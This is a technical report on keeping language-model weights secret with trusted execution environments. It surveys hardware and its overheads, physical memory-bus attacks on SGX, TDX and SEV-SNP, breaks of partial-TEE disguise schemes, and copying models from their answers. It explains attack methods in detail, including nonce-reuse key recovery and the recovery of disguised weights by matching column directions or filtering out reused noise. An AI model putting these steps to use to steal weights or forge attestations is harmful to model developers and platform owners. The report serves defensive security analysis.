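Attestation shows what a machine is running, but not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a different machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

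### Phones, PCs and data-centre chips

Most Android phones have TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the phone into an ordinary side and a protected side. iPhones have a small separate processor, the Secure Enclave, which mainly guards keys and the data for fingerprint and face recognition. Phone makers control both, and app developers normally can't install programs in either. Streaming services can use TrustZone because phone makers build the protected version of Widevine into their devices.

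Phone makers also reserve little memory for the protected side, because ordinary apps can't use reserved memory. Wang and colleagues worked around this limit by lending the protected side more memory during inference and loading the weights in step with the calculation. Their system ran language models, but they had to modify the operating system and the driver for the AI accelerator, which only a phone maker could do on a commercial phone.

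On consumer PCs, SGX could protect at most 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*. At 4 bits per weight, that is enough for

512 × 10⁶ bytes × 2 weights per byte ≈ 1 billion weights

with no space left for the engine or its working data. A phone-sized model of 4 billion weights needs four times as much. Intel has since discontinued SGX on consumer processors, partly because of its performance, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. The version for servers supports up to 1 TB, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will switch on. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, runs on its EPYC server processors.

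Servers with these features run language models with little loss of speed. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open-weight model, on a server processor with a list price of $2,130. The version with 7 billion weights ran about 5 to 6% slower in SGX and 6 to 11% slower in TDX, and still produced words faster than people read. The slowdown was greater when the work was spread over two processors, because the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them. The overhead was then 12 to 24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX, mostly because SGX's software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. Intel supplied the hardware and some of the funding for the study.

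The researchers also rented an Nvidia H100 GPU, which cost about $30,000 and had 94 GB of memory. Its confidential mode slowed the same model by 4 to 8%, with larger slowdowns on short inputs and small batches. A customer's own machine would usually have the larger slowdowns because it answers one person at a time. The H100 encrypts data traveling to and from the main processor but not the data in its own memory. Nvidia added memory encryption in the next generation.

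*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on the B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. Confidential mode slowed well-configured inference by 1 to 3%, but slowed inference with some standard software by 30 to 40%. The difference comes mainly from how the software issues commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating a token can take nearly 200 of them. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 4% longer when they were bundled into a single command. The researchers work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.

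| Hardware | Memory available | Slowdown for language models | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone on phones | Set by the phone maker, usually small | Depends heavily on the system's design | Consumers |
| SGX on PCs (discontinued) | Up to 512 MB | Model doesn't fit | Consumers with older PCs |
| SGX and TDX on servers | Up to 1 TB (SGX) | 5–11% on one processor | Cloud companies and other firms |
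| Nvidia H100 | 94 GB | 4–8% | Cloud companies and other firms |
| Nvidia B200 | 183 GB | 1–3% if well configured | Cloud companies and other firms |

Hardware that can protect a whole language model at good speed is mostly in data centres. The protected hardware in consumer devices is mostly too small or closed to outside developers, so many designs keep only part of the work inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), as Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, and Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, explain.

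### Xbox, PlayStation 3 and Ultra HD Blu-ray

Console makers relied on secrets hidden in hardware long before anyone wanted to protect a language model. Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, was meant to run only software that Microsoft had approved. When the console started, its processor read a short hidden program from another chip that contained the key for decrypting the next stage of startup. In 2002 Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, built a circuit board that tapped the connection between the two chips. Data crossed this connection unencrypted, and Microsoft seems to have relied on the connection's speed to keep hobbyists out. Huang read the hidden program and its key, which was the same in every Xbox.

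The hardware failed because the secret left the chip in plaintext. Microsoft's key management made the damage much worse, because millions of consoles shared the key that a student had found using just one. Microsoft changed the hidden code in later consoles, but hobbyists found mistakes in that version too.

Sony's PlayStation 3 checked a digital signature on its software and resisted attack for several years. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a basic error in producing the signatures. Sony used ECDSA, the method in the later WhibOx contests, with the same secret number k for every signature, a mistake that many contest entries repeated. If z is a number calculated from the software, d is Sony's private key and r is a public number derived from k, the rest of the signature is

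s = (z + r × d) / k

with all arithmetic done modulo a large public number. Any two of Sony's signatures therefore had the same r, and subtracting one from the other removes d:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

With k known, the original equation gives the private key:

d = (s₁ × k − z₁) / r

Anyone with d could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's. The attackers didn't have to open a chip to find d, because they could work it out from signatures that Sony had published. The fault was in Sony's implementation, not in the cipher or the hardware.

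CyberLink's PowerDVD relied on a TEE to play Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K version of the disc, on a PC. It needed a processor with SGX, which protected the player's keys. In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied how CyberLink dealt with the many flaws that researchers had found in SGX. Intel released fixes, but they often reached customers slowly because PC makers had to distribute them. CyberLink could refuse to send keys to unpatched PCs, which would have stopped paying customers from watching their discs, or accept processors with known flaws. The researchers found that this compromise weakened PowerDVD's security, and that an attacker with a vulnerable processor could obtain the player's keys.

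The fault was in Intel's hardware, but slow updates and CyberLink's policy on keys let attackers keep using it. A model developer whose server checks for the latest fixes would face the same choice. Intel later dropped SGX from consumer processors, which left owners of new PCs unable to play the discs with PowerDVD. A developer who depends on a TEE therefore also depends on its maker continuing to sell it.

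### Tapping a server's memory

Server processors encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips, so a simple tap like Huang's would record only ciphertext. But in 2025 two groups of researchers showed that they could defeat this protection with a cheap interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The weakness lies in how current servers encrypt memory. If K is the key, a the address in memory and x the data, the processor stores

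c = E(K, a, x)

On current servers, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. SGX on consumer PCs had also mixed in a value that changed with each write to memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Current servers also do not check that the data they read is the latest version, so an attacker can put old ciphertext back.

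Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, exploits the missing check. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts. An attacker then flips a switch to redirect some addresses to memory the attacker controls, and can corrupt encrypted data or replay old versions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works on SGX and SEV-SNP in servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard. The same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, used a memory module that reported a false size. Intel and AMD could fix that with software because the false size was already present at start-up, when it could be checked.

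WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the equipment, much of it second-hand, at under $1,000. The researchers slowed this traffic so that their equipment could record it, and within 45 minutes extracted the key that an SGX server uses for attestation, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

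The same researchers then adapted the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and called the result TEE.fail. It also costs under $1,000 and works against SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An earlier memory-tapping attack, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), reportedly needed equipment worth about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", though that almost certainly excludes the time needed to build the equipment and prepare the software.

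TEE.fail targets a signing key, which is much easier to recover than the weights. A 16-byte block can hold 32 weights of 4 bits each, and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for an attacker to list with their ciphertexts. When the processor signs a report, it handles the secret number k a few bits at a time and looks up each piece in a table. If a piece has 4 bits, the table has only 16 entries. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the software fills the table, then watches which entry the software reads back, which reveals that piece of k. Recording one signature was enough to recover k and calculate the signing key with the equation that exposed Sony's private key.

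With the signing key, Chuang and colleagues could forge valid reports for software that was not running in a TEE. The server they attacked had all its security updates. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. In the delivery scheme at the start of this section, the developer's server would accept one of these forged reports and send the model's key to an ordinary computer, where the customer could copy the weights.

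Both manufacturers said that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the new attack affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and maintained the company's position on Battering RAM and WireTap. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no countermeasures. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update, its usual way of correcting a processor after sale, could not change how the processor encrypts memory.

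### New attacks in 2026

Manufacturers fixed some flaws in 2026, but only those that could be exploited through software. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that breaks SEV-SNP without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that AMD's security processor sets up a table of who may use each part of memory when the server starts. Malicious motherboard firmware could divert the data meant for this table, so the table was never set up, yet the server reported that everything was in order. The server's operator could then read protected memory and forge attestations. The attack worked every time. AMD released firmware updates to address it.

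In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another software-only attack, on an older generation of EPYC processors called Milan. It reports extracting the root secret from which such a processor derives its attestation keys. An attacker who obtains that secret may also be able to produce the keys of a patched machine, which is a serious problem for a developer who relies on attestation to exclude unpatched ones.

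In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed DDRop, the most important new physical attack. Their interposer costs $159 in parts, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. After that, an attacker who controls the server's software needs no further physical access. The interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

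On TDX, the researchers used this to interfere with the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware normally clears a new table before using it. When the interposer dropped the writes that clear the table, entries the researchers had prepared stayed in place, and their virtual machine could reach any address. In TDX's default mode, they could then switch another virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in plaintext. If that machine were running a protected model, the copy would include the weights.

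TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents this, but that mode doesn't stop attackers from replacing the recorded hash of their own virtual machine with the hash of an approved one and then obtaining a genuine signature on the false report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, and that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models.

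| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access, control of software | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access, control of software | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, control of operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, control of software | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

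A real fix would require new processors that encrypt memory differently. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for them as of 2026.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a cloud company with a well-guarded data centre. Its customers mainly want protection from other customers, hackers and remote administrators, none of whom can plug a circuit board into a server. *TEE Anchor* also describes such sites as safer from these attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues name ways an attacker could still get access, such as through a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery or a legal order, but each takes some effort or risk.

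A customer who owns the machine has the physical access these attacks need from the day it arrives. The customer also controls the operating system, can spend months on an attack, and can buy another server after damaging one. If a developer is worried about the device owner, a manufacturer that excludes physical attacks from its TEE's threat model is therefore excluding the most likely attacker.

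Some blockchain networks have already run into this problem. They let anyone join with a server at home or in a rented room if it passes attestation, so each operator is a potential attacker. Secret, a network for private contracts, gave every participating server the same master key and relied on SGX to hide it. Chuang and colleagues tapped one server, took its private key directly from the protected program and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the server's attestation key. A developer who encrypts every customer's copy of a model with the same key takes the same risk. Separate keys help only a little, since each still unlocks the same weights.

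After TEE.fail, several of these networks began checking that servers were in known data centres, or accepting only processors on an approved list. These checks can work for a model that runs in the cloud, and perhaps for a protected appliance that the developer installs at a customer's site. They don't help with software that customers download to their own computers, because the developer already knows that the customer has physical access to the machine.

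None of the four attacks targets phones or laptops. A phone's memory is soldered in place, often directly on top of the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer and tapping the connection takes more skill. But many phones do not encrypt the memory that TrustZone protects, so someone who tapped it could read the data without any of the work on signing keys. The cheap server attacks are therefore not evidence that a model in a phone's TEE would be equally easy to copy, but there is little evidence that it would be safe either.

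### Leaks from accelerators

GPUs and other AI accelerators give an attacker other places to intercept data. On an ordinary PC, the weights travel from main memory to the graphics card over a connection called PCIe. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded this traffic with a commercial bus analyser. Most of their effort went into working out the format of Nvidia's undocumented commands. They could then rebuild complete models, both architecture and weights, with the same accuracy as the originals. They did this on three Nvidia cards with a small model that recognises handwritten digits and with versions of the image classifiers VGG and ResNet.

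The H100 and B200 encrypt their PCIe traffic in confidential mode, which should stop this kind of recording. Nvidia doesn't offer that mode on its gaming cards, but an attacker who owns a PC with one can usually copy the weights from main memory, which is far easier than tapping the connection. Hermes therefore matters most where software protection has made main memory hard to read.

An attacker can also recover a model's weights from the faint radio signals that a chip gives off as it calculates, because the signals vary with the data. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The researchers placed a probe near the chip and recorded its signals while it processed many inputs. They then used the recordings to test guesses about each weight, much as differential computation analysis tests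 guesses about a white-box key. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this attack, because the chip has to multiply by the decrypted weights.

The researchers recovered weights of convolutional networks for image recognition, but the method works through them in small groups and needs a very large number of recordings. A language model has far more weights. If an attacker could recover one weight per second, a model with 4 billion of them would take

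4 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 127 years

To be practical, the attack would have to recover many weights at once.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovers a network's architecture, but not its weights, from Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. The researchers recorded the chip's signals while it ran a network, then compared them, one layer at a time, with recordings of layers they had built themselves. They identified the type, size and settings of the layers with 99.91% accuracy in image classifiers such as MobileNet and ResNet-50. Each layer took about three hours, so a 50-layer network would take roughly six days. The attacker would still have to train the network, perhaps on the original's outputs.

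## Splitting a model between protected and ordinary hardware

On most PCs and phones, the TEE is part of the main processor and doesn't include the much faster GPU. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested the image classifier VGG16 on a desktop PC with SGX and a gaming graphics card. It processed 1.55 images per second inside the TEE and 103 on the unprotected card. TEE memory is also limited. Saini and colleagues give 16 to 64 MB as typical for TrustZone, while a single table of weights from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 224 MB in the number format these protections use.

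Designers therefore split the work. The GPU, which the device's owner can observe, does most of the multiplication, and the TEE does the rest. The goal is to leave the owner no better able to copy the model than a customer of an online service, who sees only the model's answers and can at most train an imitation on them. Some designs keep selected layers inside the TEE, some disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU, and one adds small private components to a public model. All assume that the TEE itself is secure.

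### Keeping some layers inside

DarkneTZ, published in 2020, runs the last layers of a network in the TEE and the others on ordinary hardware. Other designs protect the first layers, a random selection of layers, or the largest weights. Their designers expected the exposed part to be of little use without the protected part.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who also has a public model of the same architecture. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model, leaving its other weights unchanged. The attacker then has the app label some images, fewer than 1% of the number the developer trained on, and trains the patched model on them. The researchers tested three image classifiers on four sets of images, for a total of 12 cases. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies in one case, a ResNet18 network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories,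 and the average accuracy over all 12 cases relative to that of an attacker who has no private weights.

| Design | Inside the TEE | Accuracy of copy, ResNet18 | Average, relative to answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91× |
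| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | Light steps between layers; the rest disguised | 78.5% | 4.28× |
| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 10.9% | 1.23× |
| Answers only | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00× |

The copies made from answers alone are poor partly because the attacker could label so few images. Even so, the first five designs in the table leaked most of what the unprotected model would have leaked.

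Putting more layers inside the TEE helps, but a developer can't easily tell how many are enough. With AlexNet, one of the three classifiers, protecting the last layers worked as well as protecting everything once the TEE did 39% of the calculation for one set of images, but for another set the TEE had to do all the calculation. The average for this approach was 82%, which saves little time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the developer fine-tuning a public model on private data, which changes weights throughout the network, before deciding which part to hide.

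Hiding a few important weights has a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which alters about 0.002% of the weights and stores their true values in the TEE. Zheng and colleagues report that the team behind a later scheme, GroupCover, noticed that a trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and that the altered weights show up as clusters. An attacker can therefore identify the altered weights and retrain only those.

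### The mathematics of disguise

A disguise protects the whole table of weights without keeping any of it inside. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Before W leaves the TEE, the program multiplies each column by a secret positive number and shuffles the columns. In matrix form,

W′ = W D Π

where D contains the scaling factors and Π is the shuffle. The GPU calculates XW′, which contains the right results in the wrong order and at the wrong scale. The TEE puts them back in order and divides by the factors. For one input vector, the GPU does 4,096², or about 17 million, multiplications, and the TEE does 4,096 divisions.

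The inputs need hiding too. Once the TEE has restored the order of the results, they go on to the next layer. If the GPU received them in readable form, an attacker could compare them with the shuffled results from a moment earlier and work out the shuffle. Many designs therefore add random noise M to the input and subtract its effect afterwards:

(X + M)W′ − MW′ = XW′

Scaling and shuffling leave one property of each column intact. A column of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the usual measure of how closely two arrows u and v point the same way is their cosine similarity:

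cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Multiplying u by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that same number, so the similarity stays the same. Shuffling changes only a column's position in the table.

This gives the disguise away if the developer started from a public model. Let w₀ be a public column and w = w₀ + e the private version after fine-tuning. If the change e is a tenth as long as w₀ and at right angles to it, then

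cos(w, w₀) = 1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Even if the change were as long as the original column, the similarity would be 0.71. Two unrelated random columns with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. An attacker who compares a disguised column with all 4,096 public ones would rarely find a wrong match above 0.07, so the right one is obvious. Real columns aren't perfectly random, which somewhat narrows the gap between right and wrong matches.

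In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. It pairs each disguised column with the public column nearest to it in direction, uses the public columns to estimate the original lengths, and then briefly trains the result on a few of the app's answers. They tested it on the language models BERT and GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT, with seven datasets and five disguises. It matched columns and recovered lengths with more than 98% accuracy. The copies performed 1.67 times as well as those made from answers alone, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. The tested models are small by current standards, but larger ones should be easier to attack because their longer columns make chance matches weaker.

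ShadowNet also adds noise to the weights, which should change their directions. But it draws the noise from a small pool, with about one mask for every five filters (the small grids of weights in an image network). It sends the masks to the GPU mixed in with the filters, because the TEE needs their effect in order to subtract it. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every disguised filter from every other. When a filter's own mask is subtracted from it, the noise cancels and the remaining numbers vary far less than noise does. They then compared the recovered filters with a public model to work out their positions, and placed more than 95% correctly.

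### Hiding the directions

Of the eight earlier disguises that Wang and colleagues compared, only GroupCover (2024) hides the columns' directions. It sorts the columns into groups and replaces each column with a mixture of the columns in its group. The TEE has to undo the mixing, which takes 1/k as much computation as the original multiplication if there are k groups. With 4,096 columns and 16 groups, that is about a million multiplications per input vector, compared with 4,096 divisions for a simple rescaling. Zheng and colleagues write that GroupCover strikes a better balance than its rivals, but their comparison table rates its security as low.

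ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their attack, is much cheaper. It adds a different amount of one secret column v to every column:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and the design shuffles the columns as before. To undo this, the TEE calculates Xv once and subtracts the right multiple from each result. On a machine with SGX, inference ran 2.83 times as fast as it did with the whole model in the TEE. Against this design, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than an attacker who had only the model's answers.

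A separate team broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, observed that every column in a layer is displaced along the same direction, v. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds a direction that many columns share. The attacker can then remove whatever part of each column points that way. If P stands for this removal, Pv = 0 and

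Pw′ᵢ = pᵢPwᵢ

Removing the mask also removes one of the column's 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining 4,095, the column still points in almost the same direction as in the public model, so the attacker can match columns as before.

Liu and colleagues recovered 99.92% to 100% of the matches in six tests without querying the protected model. Their copies of three classifiers, built on ViT, BERT and GPT-2, gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

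Wang and colleagues did not prove their claim that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. They rewrote the attacker's task to look like Learning with Errors, which suggests only that someone who could solve that problem might also break ArrowCloak. They needed to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak can solve Learning with Errors. The numbers in that problem must also be random and independent, which the weights of a fine-tuned model are not. Liu and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues had found a flaw in the same argument a few weeks earlier but had not attacked the scheme.

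A developer could use more than one mask direction. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a task that has two possible answers. With 64 directions, the copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512 it agreed 48% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, although the attacker could still match nearly every column. The protection works at that point, but it no longer saves any work. Many of BERT's tables have 768 rows and 768 columns. For each input vector, the original multiplication and the correction for 512 directions take

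768 × 768 ≈ 590,000 multiplications

512 × (768 + 768) ≈ 786,000 multiplications

The TEE could do the original calculation itself in less time.

### Reused noise

The noise on the inputs causes a separate problem. The TEE has to subtract the noise's effect, MW′, but calculating MW′ from scratch takes as much work as the multiplication that the GPU was supposed to take over. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer for this calculation in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, or over two seconds per token.

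A shortcut is to prepare a small number K of noise patterns, n₁ to n_K, together with their effects. For each new input the TEE mixes them in random proportions α:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

With ten patterns, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. Every mixture of the ten patterns lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of this model's 14,336-dimensional space, although the noise looks new each time because the proportions change.

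The attacker controls the GPU, so they can send the TEE a row of zeros in place of a real result. The TEE adds noise, shuffles the row and sends it back, so the output is pure noise. About ten of these samples are enough to map the whole slice that contains the noise, and a filter like the one that defeated ArrowCloak then removes the noise from everything the TEE sends. Next, the attacker submits a row with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and sees where the 1 comes out. Repeating this for each position reveals the shuffle.

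The attack took about 6.2 minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-weight model, or about 3.3 hours for all 32 layers at that rate. One layer of the 405-billion-weight version took 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8-billion-weight model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Using more noise patterns lengthened the attack but did not prevent it.

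Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, a 2024 design for language models. They added the shortcut because they considered the design too slow without it. They measured a wait of 187 seconds for the first token of an answer with fresh noise every time, compared with 3.6 seconds with the shortcut. Their result therefore applies to a practical version of TransLinkGuard and not necessarily to the published one.

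The same flaw affects the checks that SOTER and a later design, TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results. Both insert test inputs with known answers among the real inputs. The test inputs are also mixtures of a few fixed patterns, so an attacker who has worked out those patterns can answer the tests correctly and tamper with the other results.

Noise that the developer calculates in advance and uses only once would be safe, but a language model gets through it quickly. Even if the TEE can regenerate the noise itself from a short seed, it needs the stored effects. For one table per layer of this model, these take up

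4,096 numbers × 4 bytes × 32 layers ≈ 0.5 MB per token

An answer of a thousand tokens would use up about half a gigabyte.

### Repairs still awaiting an outside test

MirageNet, the 2026 design by Zheng and colleagues, protects image networks. It splits each filter into a remainder and a combination of patches shared across filters, then adds decoys and shuffles the pieces. The GPU applies all the pieces to the image, and the TEE combines the results from the real ones. Zheng and colleagues report that this reduces theft to the level of guessing. They also claim 16% less overhead than comparable schemes in their abstract, but the number still has a note beside it to replace it with the real value.

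The design also has features that resemble the ones attackers exploited elsewhere. In its efficient version, every filter in a layer loses the same combination of patches. If Wᵢ and Wⱼ are two original filters and Bᵢ and Bⱼ their remainders, then

Bᵢ − Bⱼ = Wᵢ − Wⱼ

and the disguise cancels. The TEE also appears to rely on noise whose effect it calculated in advance. The shuffling and decoys may hide both weaknesses well enough, but that needs testing by someone other than the designers.

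*LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) disguises language models with masks that look dense but come from a few underlying directions. Its developers report that the protected model took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected one, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE, and that their attacks did no better than attacks using only the model's answers. Since the masks share a small set of directions, the method of Liu and colleagues would be an obvious test. *Amulet* (2025) transforms the entire model before use, so that data enters and leaves the TEE only once per inference. It takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, and its developers claim to have proved it secure. ArrowCloak also came with a security argument, so an independent check of Amulet's proof would be more useful than further tests by Amulet's developers.

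The higher overhead fits a pattern described in *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues), in which fast schemes are insecure and those with guarantees are slow. Better hardware could make this choice unnecessary. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran whole models, including chat assistants, in a newer kind of Arm TEE with at most 22% overhead.

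### Private additions to a public model

Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice to avoid the weakness they had found in the others. The developer takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds small new layers, called slices, alongside the existing ones. Only the slices are trained on the private data. A slice starts out about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into. The training program then removes the least useful slices, a few at a time, as long as accuracy holds up. On the customer's device, the GPU runs the heavy layers of the public model and the TEE runs the slices, so an attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets only the public model, which was already free to download.

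The TEE did 5% of the calculation on average. On the PC with the gaming card, TEESlice processed between 41 and 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 with everything in the TEE and 103 to 495 with no protection. The GPU accounted for 3% of the time, the slices took 40%, and moving data in and out of the TEE took most of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy overall. The average loss was tiny, but in one case accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%. They also tried the method on BART, a small language model, and the attacker again did no better than with the model's answers alone. They expect the method to suit large language models, which developers often adapt by training small additions, but they did not test it on one.

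TEESlice still has to add noise to mask the data that passes between the TEE and the GPU. Otherwise an attacker could calculate each slice's weights from its inputs and outputs. TEESlice uses each piece of noise only once, which avoids the flaw that Saini and colleagues exploited. Reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of noise. Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could fetch more from the developer when it ran low, which would require going online occasionally.

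### Models without a public relative

The attacks on DarkneTZ, ShadowNet and ArrowCloak all used a public model as a reference. Someone who fine-tunes a public model keeps secret only the difference between the two, and an attacker can get the rest from the public version. A model trained from scratch has no public version to compare against. Its 4,096 shuffled columns could be in any of more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ orders, and comparing their directions with those in an unrelated model would produce only chance similarities.

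Wang and colleagues assume that developers will start from public models, since training a large one from scratch costs too much for most. The few companies that can afford it can hide their weights better, but their advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of possible orders. The attack on reused noise needs no public model. SOTER multiplies all the weights of an exposed layer by the same number, so even without a public model to compare against, the attacker learns each weight's size relative to the others. And if someone extracts one version of a model and the developer fine-tunes that version to make the next, an attacker can use the old version in place of a public model.

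These companies also cannot easily use TEESlice, the design that held up best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because it needs a public model to leave outside the TEE. A company could publish its own base model and hide only the additions, but the base may be the part it most wants to protect.

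## Copying a model from its answers

A customer who can't get at a model's weights can still ask it questions and keep the answers. A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent this, because the app has to show the customer its results. Copying from answers resembles filming a cinema screen, except that the person with the camera has the whole film after two hours. Nobody can record a whole language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts only ten tokens long is

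32,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵

The copier collects a tiny sample of the model's answers, then either calculates the model's weights from them or trains a new model to behave the same way.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two aims for a copy. Accuracy is how well the copy does a task, such as the share of test images it labels correctly. Fidelity is how closely it agrees with the original, including the original's mistakes. Perfect fidelity means

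copy(p) = original(p) for every valid input p

If the original and the copy each get 90% of a test right, they may agree on as little as 80% of it, because their mistakes can fall on different questions. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone designing images to fool the original needs fidelity, because an image that fools the copy has to fool the original too.

### Solving for the weights of a small network

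An attacker can sometimes calculate a small network's weights exactly, or find others that do the same job. Take a network with one input x and a single ReLU step:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4)

The output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker who tries enough values finds the bend and the slope, and can write

f(x) = 6 × max(0, x − 2)

The two formulas use different weights but agree for every x. In a network with many inputs, the attacker changes one input at a time by a small amount and measures the slope on both sides of each bend. The differences in slope reveal the weights behind that bend.

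According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers first did this in 2019 for networks with two layers, using gradients that the model supplied. Others then estimated the gradients from answers alone and extended the method to deeper networks. The method still doesn't work on commercial language models. Their inputs are tokens, which can't be changed by a tiny amount, and they contain components that the method can't handle. These models are also orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way, and a hosted service rounds its answers. Running the model locally might give the attacker more precise answers, but it wouldn't remove the other obstacles.

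### Recovering one layer of a large model

Carlini and colleagues did recover part of several commercial language models. The last layer of such a model turns an internal list of h numbers, g, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W g

In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, h is 4,096 and there are 32,000 scores. The scores can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects the full list of scores for slightly more than 4,096 random prompts can count these ways with singular value decomposition, the calculation that also defeated ArrowCloak. The count gives h, the model's width, and the same calculation gives the table

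W′ = W G

where G is an unknown table with h rows and columns. The scores alone can't reveal G, because a model with the last layer WG and internal numbers G⁻¹g would produce exactly the same ones.

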